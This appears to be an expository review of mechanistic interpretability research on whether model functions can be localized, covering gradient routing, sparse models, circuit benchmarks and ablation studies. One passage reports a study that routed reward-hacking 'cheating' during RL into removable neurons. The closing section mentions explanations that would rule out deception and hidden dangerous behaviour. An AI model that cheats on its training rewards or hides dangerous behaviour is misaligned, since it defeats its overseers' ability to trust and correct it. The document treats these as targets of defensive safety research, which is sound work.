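Ordinary training can sometimes put a feature in one place. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, proved this for a simplified model with three attention heads. The model learns two tasks from inputs U, V and W, each of which is randomly 1 or −1:

- In task A, the right answer is bV, and U is present but irrelevant.
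- In task B, the right answer is aU + cW.

The model has to give U the same weight in both tasks, and the best compromise is a/2. Nguyen and colleagues proved that training from small random weights concentrates this conflicting feature in a particular head. Removing that head lowers the average squared error on task A from a²/4 to zero but raises it on task B from a²/4 to a².

The researchers also found that removing a few attention heads improved some real models at a task. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, removing at most three heads raised arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5%. But they don't know whether conflicting tasks are the reason, and their simplified model started with its features already separated.

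Gradient routing lets researchers choose where a network learns a function. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which specifies how to change every parameter to reduce the error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked some of these changes depending on the example's subject, so that the network could learn about a given subject only in certain parameters.

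Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They let the digits 0 to 4 affect only one half of these numbers, and 5 to 9 only the other half. A separate network that received only the half for 5 to 9 couldn't reconstruct 0 to 4.

Cloud and colleagues also trained a language model so that, in most of its layers, learning to predict the word "California" could affect only one dimension of the residual stream. That dimension also came to promote related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not restricted those words to it. They call this tendency of related material to collect in the same place *absorption*. Adding a single number to that dimension made the model write about California.

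Later studies used the approach to make knowledge removable. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Wikipedia with some heads and neurons reserved for biology, then deleted those heads and neurons. Learning everything else took about 6% more computation. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, less of the Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

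In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added separate modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had almost the same effect as never training the model on that subject. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to cheating. As they trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model further, they routed detected examples to a removable set of neurons. Deleting these neurons almost eliminated the cheating, including kinds the detector couldn't recognise.

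These results are good evidence that fairly large networks can keep some functions in places that people choose. But a module contains only what is specific to its subject. In one of Roland and colleagues' experiments, a model without its module for stories about deadlines still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model did after 61% of its training. The figure was similar, 65%, for a model that had never seen those stories. Most of the ability to predict them therefore came from the shared parts of the network.

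Gradient routing is also a form of direct localization, so it doesn't explain how the chosen neurons work. Because the researchers decide where the knowledge goes, their success doesn't show how ordinary training would have divided it.

### The case for localized hardware

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, attribute the spread of functions across components partly to hardware. Modern chips exchange large amounts of data very quickly, which makes densely connected networks practical to train. They argue that slower communication would force engineers to design systems with fewer connections and more capable individual parts, and that these systems would be easier to interpret.

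Their argument is an analogy with simpler statistical models. In a generalized additive model, for example, the prediction is a sum of separate functions of each input:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Some models let anyone see what each input contributes. They can compete with neural networks on small tables of data, but they can't represent interactions between inputs unless someone adds further terms. Interactions matter most in images and language, which are also the cases holists care about, and Seet and colleagues accept that localized models of this kind do worse there.

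Seet and colleagues offer the brain as a precedent, because its neurons communicate slowly and doctors can change behaviour by stimulating particular regions. Yet Burnston and Weiskopf describe brain regions that take part in many functions, so slow communication evidently doesn't guarantee that each region has a separate function. Seet and colleagues survey possible hardware but don't test their proposal. The closest evidence they cite is an experiment in which a penalty on long connections made small networks more modular, with only a slight loss of performance.

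### What a local model can show about an ordinary one

A circuit found in a sparse model gives researchers a hypothesis about dense models, which they still have to test. One such test succeeded when a dense model made the predicted mistake on long lists, though it could have made that mistake for another reason.

Gao and colleagues tried a more direct test by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. They added a *bridge* before each attention and MLP layer to translate activations between the two models. They trained the sparse model and the bridges so that the computation could switch from either model to the other at any bridge and still produce nearly the same output as the dense model.

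They then gave both models a string that began with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's component that records the type of mark so that it indicated a single mark, and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

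The dense model therefore has a direction that encodes the type of quotation mark, and the sparse model helped the researchers find it. This doesn't show that the dense model has the rest of the circuit. The researchers had also trained the sparse model to match the dense one, so the agreement between them is less surprising than it would be if they had been trained separately.

Korznikov and colleagues worked in the other direction, from a local model to a distributed one. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of an MLP layer of 8,192 specialised neurons from their model. The copy was close but not perfect. They then compared which neurons were active at the same time in the two layers. Most of the activity associated with each original neuron was concentrated in about 20 neurons of the dense layer, and each dense neuron mixed contributions from about 150 original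 neurons. One dense neuron combined four unrelated patterns, including one for parts of the body and one for expressions of time.

Two layers can thus compute nearly the same thing even though one has specialised neurons and the other has neurons that each serve many functions. This is strong evidence that a function can be spread across neurons because the layer has too few of them, rather than because of the task itself. It doesn't prove that ordinary networks become distributed in the same way, since they don't learn by copying a sparse layer.

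Researchers can also use local models to check the tools they apply to ordinary ones, because the real components of local models are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on the same layer and compared the directions they found with those that the layer's neurons actually add to the stream. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder scored 0.71 and the autoencoder 0.47. The layer was an ideal case for both methods, since its output was a sum of eight directions from a fixed list. Neither method is likely to recover the components of an ordinary model more accurately.

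## Experiments that could decide between the positions

Holists and defenders of partial attribution can both explain most results after the fact. When researchers find a small circuit, defenders can point to what it reproduces, and holists can point to what it leaves out. An experiment is a better test if the two sides expect different outcomes before anyone runs it. Their arguments imply different answers to at least six questions:

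| Question | A holist should expect | A defender should expect |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the network does a faithful explanation need? | Nearly all of it, once researchers ask for high faithfulness | More as the standard rises, but still a small part |
| Do small ablations predict large ones? | No, because interactions among many components dominate | Yes, using separate contributions and a few simple interactions |
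| Do roles persist when the format or the inputs change? | No, they change unpredictably | Yes, or they change with contexts that researchers can specify |
| Do the accounts that fit a behaviour agree? | No, many incompatible accounts fit equally well | They agree at least about what interventions will do |
| Does locating a function help to change it? | No, edits work as well elsewhere | Yes, edits there work better or have fewer side effects |
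| Can methods recover mechanisms that researchers already know? | Only if the parts hardly interact | Yes, even if the parts interact |

### How much of the network an explanation needs

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark that measures faithfulness for a series of circuits, from 0.1% of a model's connections up to all of them. As in Kisako and colleagues' experiments, connections outside the circuit carry signals from an altered prompt. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit with a proportion k of the connections, the *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is

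CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1.

The best possible score is 0. If circuits were useless below a certain size and matched the full model above it, the score would equal that size as a fraction of the model's connections. A score of 0.01 would then mean that 1% of the connections were enough. Real curves are less tidy, but the score still indicates roughly what share of the connections is needed.

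Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported results on test data that people submitting methods couldn't see. These are the lowest distances for Llama-3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Task | Lowest CMD | CMD of random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right name | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 0.09 | 0.74 |
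| Easy science questions | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Hard science questions | 0.18 | 0.74 |

The first two results are what defenders would hope for. The distance is greater on the more realistic tasks, as holists would expect, but part of the increase may reflect the methods. Researchers had studied name-finding and arithmetic for years, while Mueller and colleagues chose the other tasks because few people had studied them. The distance also depends on the model, since the lowest distance for easy science questions was only 0.03 in the smaller Gemma-2.

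These figures probably understate the problem. The rest of the network carries activations from a similar prompt, so it supplies everything the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the text is a multiple-choice question, and the circuit has to account only for the difference. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit research, reports that switching the ablation method can even reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that a circuit's apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of the selected components instead of only the selected connections.

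A stricter standard also requires more subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues needed 150 instead of six to make one prediction withstand attacks, though 150 is still a small part of the roughly 10,000 in use.

Simple descriptions of a component can miss much of what it does on ordinary text. In the online discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, researchers estimated that replacing induction heads with a program that only continues repeated patterns would recover 10 to 20% of the performance lost by mean-ablating those heads. A simple description worked better for a GPT-2 head that makes the model less likely to repeat earlier words. Restricting the head to this function preserved 77% of its effect on ordinary text, but restricting it to a more specific account of how it works preserved only 30 to 40%.

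One participant argued that recovering even 90% of the performance of a model like GPT-4 would be too little. Much of that performance comes from abilities that the far weaker GPT-2 also has, such as basic grammar. By the participant's rough calculation, an explanation that recovered less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would do no better than the earlier GPT-3.5, so it might leave out whatever made GPT-4 more dangerous. Another participant replied that GPT-4's advantage probably comes from a few crucial places, which an explanation could cover without reaching 98% everywhere.

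The defenders' case would be much weaker if, for most behaviours, a circuit had to include most of the network to come close to the model's performance. The same would be true of the holists' case if a few per cent of the connections were enough on hard tasks as well as easy ones, for individual prompts as well as on average, and with several kinds of ablation.

### Predicting large ablations from small ones

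If functions divide into contributions with a few simple interactions, researchers should be able to measure these on small ablations and predict larger ones. The prediction for removing a set of components would be

predicted loss = Σ aᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ

where the first sum covers the components in the set and the second covers the pairs. Interactions among three or more components are missing from the formula. If holists are right about their importance, the predictions should get much worse as the set grows.

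In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) ran a simpler version of this test, without the pairs, mainly on image-recognition networks. One network had 2,306 filters, each of which looks for a small pattern across the whole image. They removed a random 10% of the filters 50,000 times, each time recording the network's margin in favour of the right answer. For each image, they then fitted one score per filter so that the sum of the scores would predict the margin.

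On new random sets of the same size (10% of the filters), the predictions had an average correlation of 0.74 with the real margins. The correlation fell to 0.70 when the researchers removed 12.5% of the filters and to 0.68 when they removed 15%. Squaring these figures shows that the filters' separate contributions account for roughly 55% of the variation at 10% and 46% at 15%, so the predictions get worse only gradually. But going from 10% to 15% is a modest extrapolation, and the result doesn't show whether the rest of the variation comes from interactions within a few pairs of filters or from many complicated interactions.

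Interactions probably matter even for the half that the scores explain, because a fitted score, like a Shapley value, includes an average of the filter's interactions with the others. In a larger network, the fitted scores correlated at 0.65 with the real margins, compared with only 0.34 for scores from removing one filter at a time.

Shah and colleagues report that their scores are also predictive for two language models, but other research shows that single scores can be badly misleading there. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched the heads of GPT-2 on the name-finding task. Patching all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68 logits, but patching only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7. With the circuit already patched, patching the other 118 heads therefore raised the margin by about one logit. In the intact model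 those heads seem to help slightly, since Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced only 87% of the margin without them (though with a different ablation). One fixed score per head can't represent a contribution that changes sign, but terms for pairs of heads might.

The backups in the same circuit give another example. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found that patching the backups lowered the margin by 0.74, while patching the name movers lowered it by only 0.14. When they also stopped later heads from compensating, patching the name movers had the larger effect, lowering the margin by 1.16, compared with 0.60 for the backups.

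The choice of prompts also affects the result. If components didn't interact with the rest of the network, noising and denoising would rank them in the same order. On name-finding in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the altered prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.51 when it used unrelated names. In a larger GPT-2, the correlation with unrelated names was as low as 0.15. A test that used only very similar prompts would therefore favour defenders.

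Researchers can ignore interactions for some purposes. Butler and colleagues modeled interactions between heads in Llama-3.1 and found that interactions within a layer became more important in deeper layers. But they used the results to choose which heads to remove, and *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports finding five heads important for mathematics about as well without interaction terms. That search took 300 evaluations across the whole model, while Butler and colleagues' method took 500 for only three layers.

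A decisive experiment would use small ablations of a language model to fit two sums, one of single-component effects and one that also includes terms for pairs. It would then test their predictions on much larger ablations that still leave the model with some ability, because total failure is easy to predict. If the pair terms barely helped and the predictions soon became useless as more components were removed, the result would count against defenders. Holists would lose support if the pair terms explained most of the variation left over from the first sum, and continued to do so for larger ablations.

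### When the format or the inputs change

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known warning about stability. It examined how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. It identified a small set of heads and MLP layers that affect the output directly, including some "correct letter" heads that seemed to represent an option's place in the list, such as "the third item". Reducing these heads to a few directions did not harm performance on ordinary questions. But when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random ones, this account explained only part of what the heads did.

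A holist can say that the heads never had the role the researchers gave them, while a defender can say that the researchers had found one of several roles. Later work gives defenders some support. Mueller and colleagues tested a similar idea in smaller models, using prompts with random letters from the start. They looked for directions in the residual stream that represent the position of the right answer. Suppose the right answer is the fourth option in one prompt and the second in another. If researchers copy the position from the second prompt into the first, the model should choose whatever letter labels the second option in the first prompt. On the test data that Arad and colleagues used, this worked at the best layer in 91% of cases in Llama-3.1 and 93% in Gemma-2.

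So these models represent position separately from the letter. But the researchers had trained the directions on prompts like those in the test, which made it easier than the test that caused trouble in Chinchilla. The result also doesn't show which heads use the information.

Makou and colleagues changed the inputs while keeping the task the same. They gave five Pythia models sequences such as "A B C D … A B C", which the models should continue with D. They sorted the tokens into four groups by frequency, and added a mixed group. They then ran an automatic circuit search three times for each group in each model, producing 75 circuits.

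Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one group also helped with the others, even though the circuits looked specialised (those for rare tokens were larger, for instance). In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between rare and common tokens without disrupting the copying. They found a similar pattern in a smaller study of verb agreement.

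To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue, and to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer after another. This time the circuits differed in what they did as well as in their connections. The negative result for rare and common tokens is therefore fairly convincing, though it concerns a simple task and one kind of change.

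Other evidence suggests that explanations may be more stable if they describe steps rather than components. Hu and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which the algorithm in a circuit stayed much the same across training, tasks or model sizes while the components changed. Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 study of name-finding in which the circuits for individual prompts fell into recurring families, depending on the sentence's wording. That is encouraging for contextual decomposition, which works only if there are far fewer contexts than prompts. But they also cite research showing that the name-finding circuit fails systematically on some harmless inputs, and Li and Subramani's neuron-level circuits varied from one example to the next.

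Defenders would lose the argument if every new format required a new set of roles that nobody could have worked out from the old ones. Holists would need another explanation if roles researchers assigned on some formats regularly predicted the effects of interventions on others.

### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of interpretability pick out a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

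They first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They ran each circuit with everything else removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each one, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate that fitted its activations. They found an average of 536 ways per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Out of 56 algorithms for exclusive-or, they tried two:

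- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The researchers looked for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate results. Copying a group's activations from one input to another had to change the network's output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test, with a total of 159 different placements in the network.

The number of explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two to five neurons each, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second. There were fewer explanations when the researchers trained a network on up to four functions at once, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. The problem also occurred outside logic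 gates, in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

Holists can fairly ask which of 45,543 explanations describes how the network really divides its computation among its components. Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results.

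That reply is partly right, but physicists have proved that the two formulations agree, and nobody has shown this for the 45,543 explanations. If two of them predict different results for some intervention, researchers can carry it out and reject at least one. Many would probably fail such a test, because the first method checked only whether a circuit worked by itself, not whether it predicted what would happen in the full network. The second method did use interventions, but it still left 159 placements. Choosing the simplest explanation also left more than one.

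The lack of a unique explanation can be harmless. When Makou and colleagues repeated their circuit search on the same group of tokens, they found different connections that did the same job. A researcher would have learned much the same about how the model copies from any of these circuits. The lack of a unique explanation would damage the defenders' position if explanations that had passed every test so far kept giving different predictions for the next one. If the predictions instead converged as researchers added tests, holists could object to little except the choice of words.

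### Whether locating a function helps to change it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that researchers who know where a model stores a fact can change the fact by editing that place. They used causal tracing, a form of denoising in which researchers add noise to the subject of a sentence and then restore the activations in one place to see whether the right answer comes back. For each fact, they compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well they could replace the fact by editing that layer's MLP weights.

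Tracing was not useful for choosing which layer to edit. The researchers also tried variants of the task, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In one variant, the tracing results were related to editing success, but which layer was edited predicted success far better.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked whether a behaviour must be located in one part of a model if an edit there changes it as intended. They developed a way to find the best edit at any location, and found a case in which edits at random locations could be as effective as training the whole model.

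These results make sense if an edit can override a mechanism from outside it, just as someone can change the total on a bill without finding the item that was wrong. A successful edit, whether in the expected place or elsewhere, therefore doesn't prove whether researchers located a fact correctly. A fairer test would limit what the edit can do and measure its side effects.

Shah and colleagues edited networks only by removing components. They trained an image classifier on pictures in which a blue square often accompanied aeroplanes, so that adding the square to other pictures misled it. Using ten pairs of images with and without the square, they chose 25 filters to remove. Accuracy on new images with the square rose from 37% to 84%, while accuracy on images without it changed by no more than one percentage point. In another network, removing eight of 22,720 filters lowered accuracy on chain-link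 fences from 66% to 20% and preserved overall accuracy. Removing 26 filters from a classifier of faces raised accuracy on the group it had classified least accurately from 47% to 85%, but lowered overall accuracy by 5%.

These edits are good evidence for partial attribution, because the researchers used the filters' scores to predict what removing the filters would do. The scores didn't show what any of the filters detected, so the edits are weaker evidence that anyone understood the mechanism.

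For language models, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues measured how selectively researchers can disable a task by patching heads. Their main measures are

kill = loss from patching the circuit ÷ loss from patching all heads

net = kill on the chosen task − average kill on other tasks

They also limit how much any one task can affect the result. The tests covered five tasks on each of three models, with circuits of up to about 25 heads, and gave more weight to small circuits. The method, which learns from removing heads in groups, found circuits that did nearly four times as much damage to their own task as to the others. The average damage was 0.65 to their own task (the "kill") and 0.17 to the others, a difference (the "net") of 0.48.

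This result is more encouraging than Li and Subramani's finding that ablating a task's own circuit hurt performance only slightly more than ablating another task's. The results may differ because Li and Subramani's circuits included whole MLP layers, which probably serve many tasks. Surprisingly, patching one head at a time gave almost the same averages (0.64 and 0.47) as removing heads in groups, although the group method did better when the researchers tuned it for each task.

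A circuit that reproduces a behaviour well may still be the wrong one to remove. One rival method scored 0.58 on faithfulness, against 0.59 for the proposed method, but the rival's net score was only 0.36. Researchers who want to disable a behaviour should therefore test removal directly.

A stronger test would compare edits to the located components with equally large edits to random components from the same layers. If edits to the located components were no more selective, knowing the location would be useless for control, even if it explained other things. The opposite result would be hard for holists to explain, especially if researchers had also predicted the side effects.

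### Networks with known answers

When a method fails to find a mechanism in an ordinary model, researchers can't be sure whether the method is bad or there is nothing to find. They can avoid this problem by building the mechanism into a network themselves. MIB includes one such network, trained to use a known circuit to find the right name. It scores each method on how well it ranks the circuit's connections above the others, and guessing would score 0.5.

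In tests by Mueller and colleagues, the best method scored 0.81, while measuring the exact effect of each connection, one at a time, scored 0.28, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that this method did badly partly because they had to run it on fewer examples, and partly because the effects of individual connections may not predict their combined effect. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compared three methods on 16 networks with known circuits. Between 72 and 81% of the methods' errors were connections they missed, rather than ones they wrongly included. If methods also mostly miss connections in ordinary models, published circuits may make functions look more local than they are.

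Holists can object that many planted mechanisms are too easy. Researchers often create them with Tracr, a program that compiles a written algorithm into a transformer. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues checked 129 of these compiled networks and found no measurable interaction in 99, because Tracr stores each variable separately. InterpBench, the benchmark they came from, also includes more realistic networks trained to follow the same algorithms, and those may have more interactions. But a method's success where parts don't interact is weak evidence that it will work where they do. A harder benchmark would include backup components and functions that need many components at once.

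After locating the components, researchers still have to explain what each one does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can do this. It contains 84 circuits with 163 components whose roles are known from the original algorithms.

Another part of MIB tests for plausible mechanisms that nobody deliberately built into the models. For two-digit addition, the assumed algorithm carries the one. The best methods located the carried digit well enough to predict the effects of a swap in only 65% of cases in Llama-3.1 and 44% in Gemma-2. The methods may have failed, or the models may not carry digits at all, since Nikankin and colleagues and Feucht and colleagues describe quite different ways of adding.

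More flexible methods get better scores. In the 2025 competition, a new method raised the average success rate from 58% to 70% for swapping the country that Llama-3.1 associates with a city. But Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method may find a variable that isn't in the model, because the method itself has learned to compute it.

Researchers have continued to make progress on finding circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the lowest distances (lower is better) on three of the five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second-lowest on the other two. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues compared their method with a recent rival on 12 combinations of model and task. Their method's average distance was about 0.24, compared with about 0.92 for the rival. But the rival's circuits reproduced the behaviour at smaller sizes, and the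 rival scored poorly because its larger circuits favoured the right answer even more strongly than the full model did.

Which method is better depends on the measure. MIB's distance gives the same weight to the step from 1% to 2% of the network as to the step from 50% to 51%. In one example, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues compared two series of circuits. The first worked fairly well from the smallest size. The second did nothing until it had about 1% of the components, and then overshot. The second series did slightly better on MIB's measures, but the first did clearly better on a measure that gave more weight to small circuits. That measure seems more relevant to a dispute about whether a few components are enough.

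### Pragmatic and ambitious aims

People who agree on all these results may still disagree about whether explanation by parts has succeeded, because they want different things from it. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on tasks with a clear outcome. Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should still try to understand networks fully, and that they were making progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. Gao's own team had just trained the sparse models whose circuits were about 16 times smaller.

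The disagreement is older than these essays. Sceptics in the earlier online discussion had recommended that researchers either use interpretability for something practical and compare it with other methods, or test whether the ambitious hopes were realistic. They saw less value in extending mediocre explanations to larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* now lists the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six orientations within the field, each with its own goals and assumptions.

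By the pragmatic standard, a partial attribution is worth having if it helps people predict or control a model better than they could without it. It doesn't have to be unique or cover most of the network. Shah and colleagues' removal of the blue-square rule would count as a success. But such a success doesn't always support explanation by parts. If a simple probe or ordinary retraining works just as well, knowing what the components do has added nothing, and the result is equally compatible with holism.

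The effort needed to produce a faithful explanation matters much more under the ambitious standard. Someone who wants to show that a model has no hidden dangerous behaviour needs to explain more than most of what it does because, as Hendrycks and Hiscott warned, the risks may lie in what the explanation leaves out. One participant in the online discussion thought that ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features would require an explanation that was about 99.9% complete. An engineer who only wants to remove a known fault can manage with a far less complete explanation.
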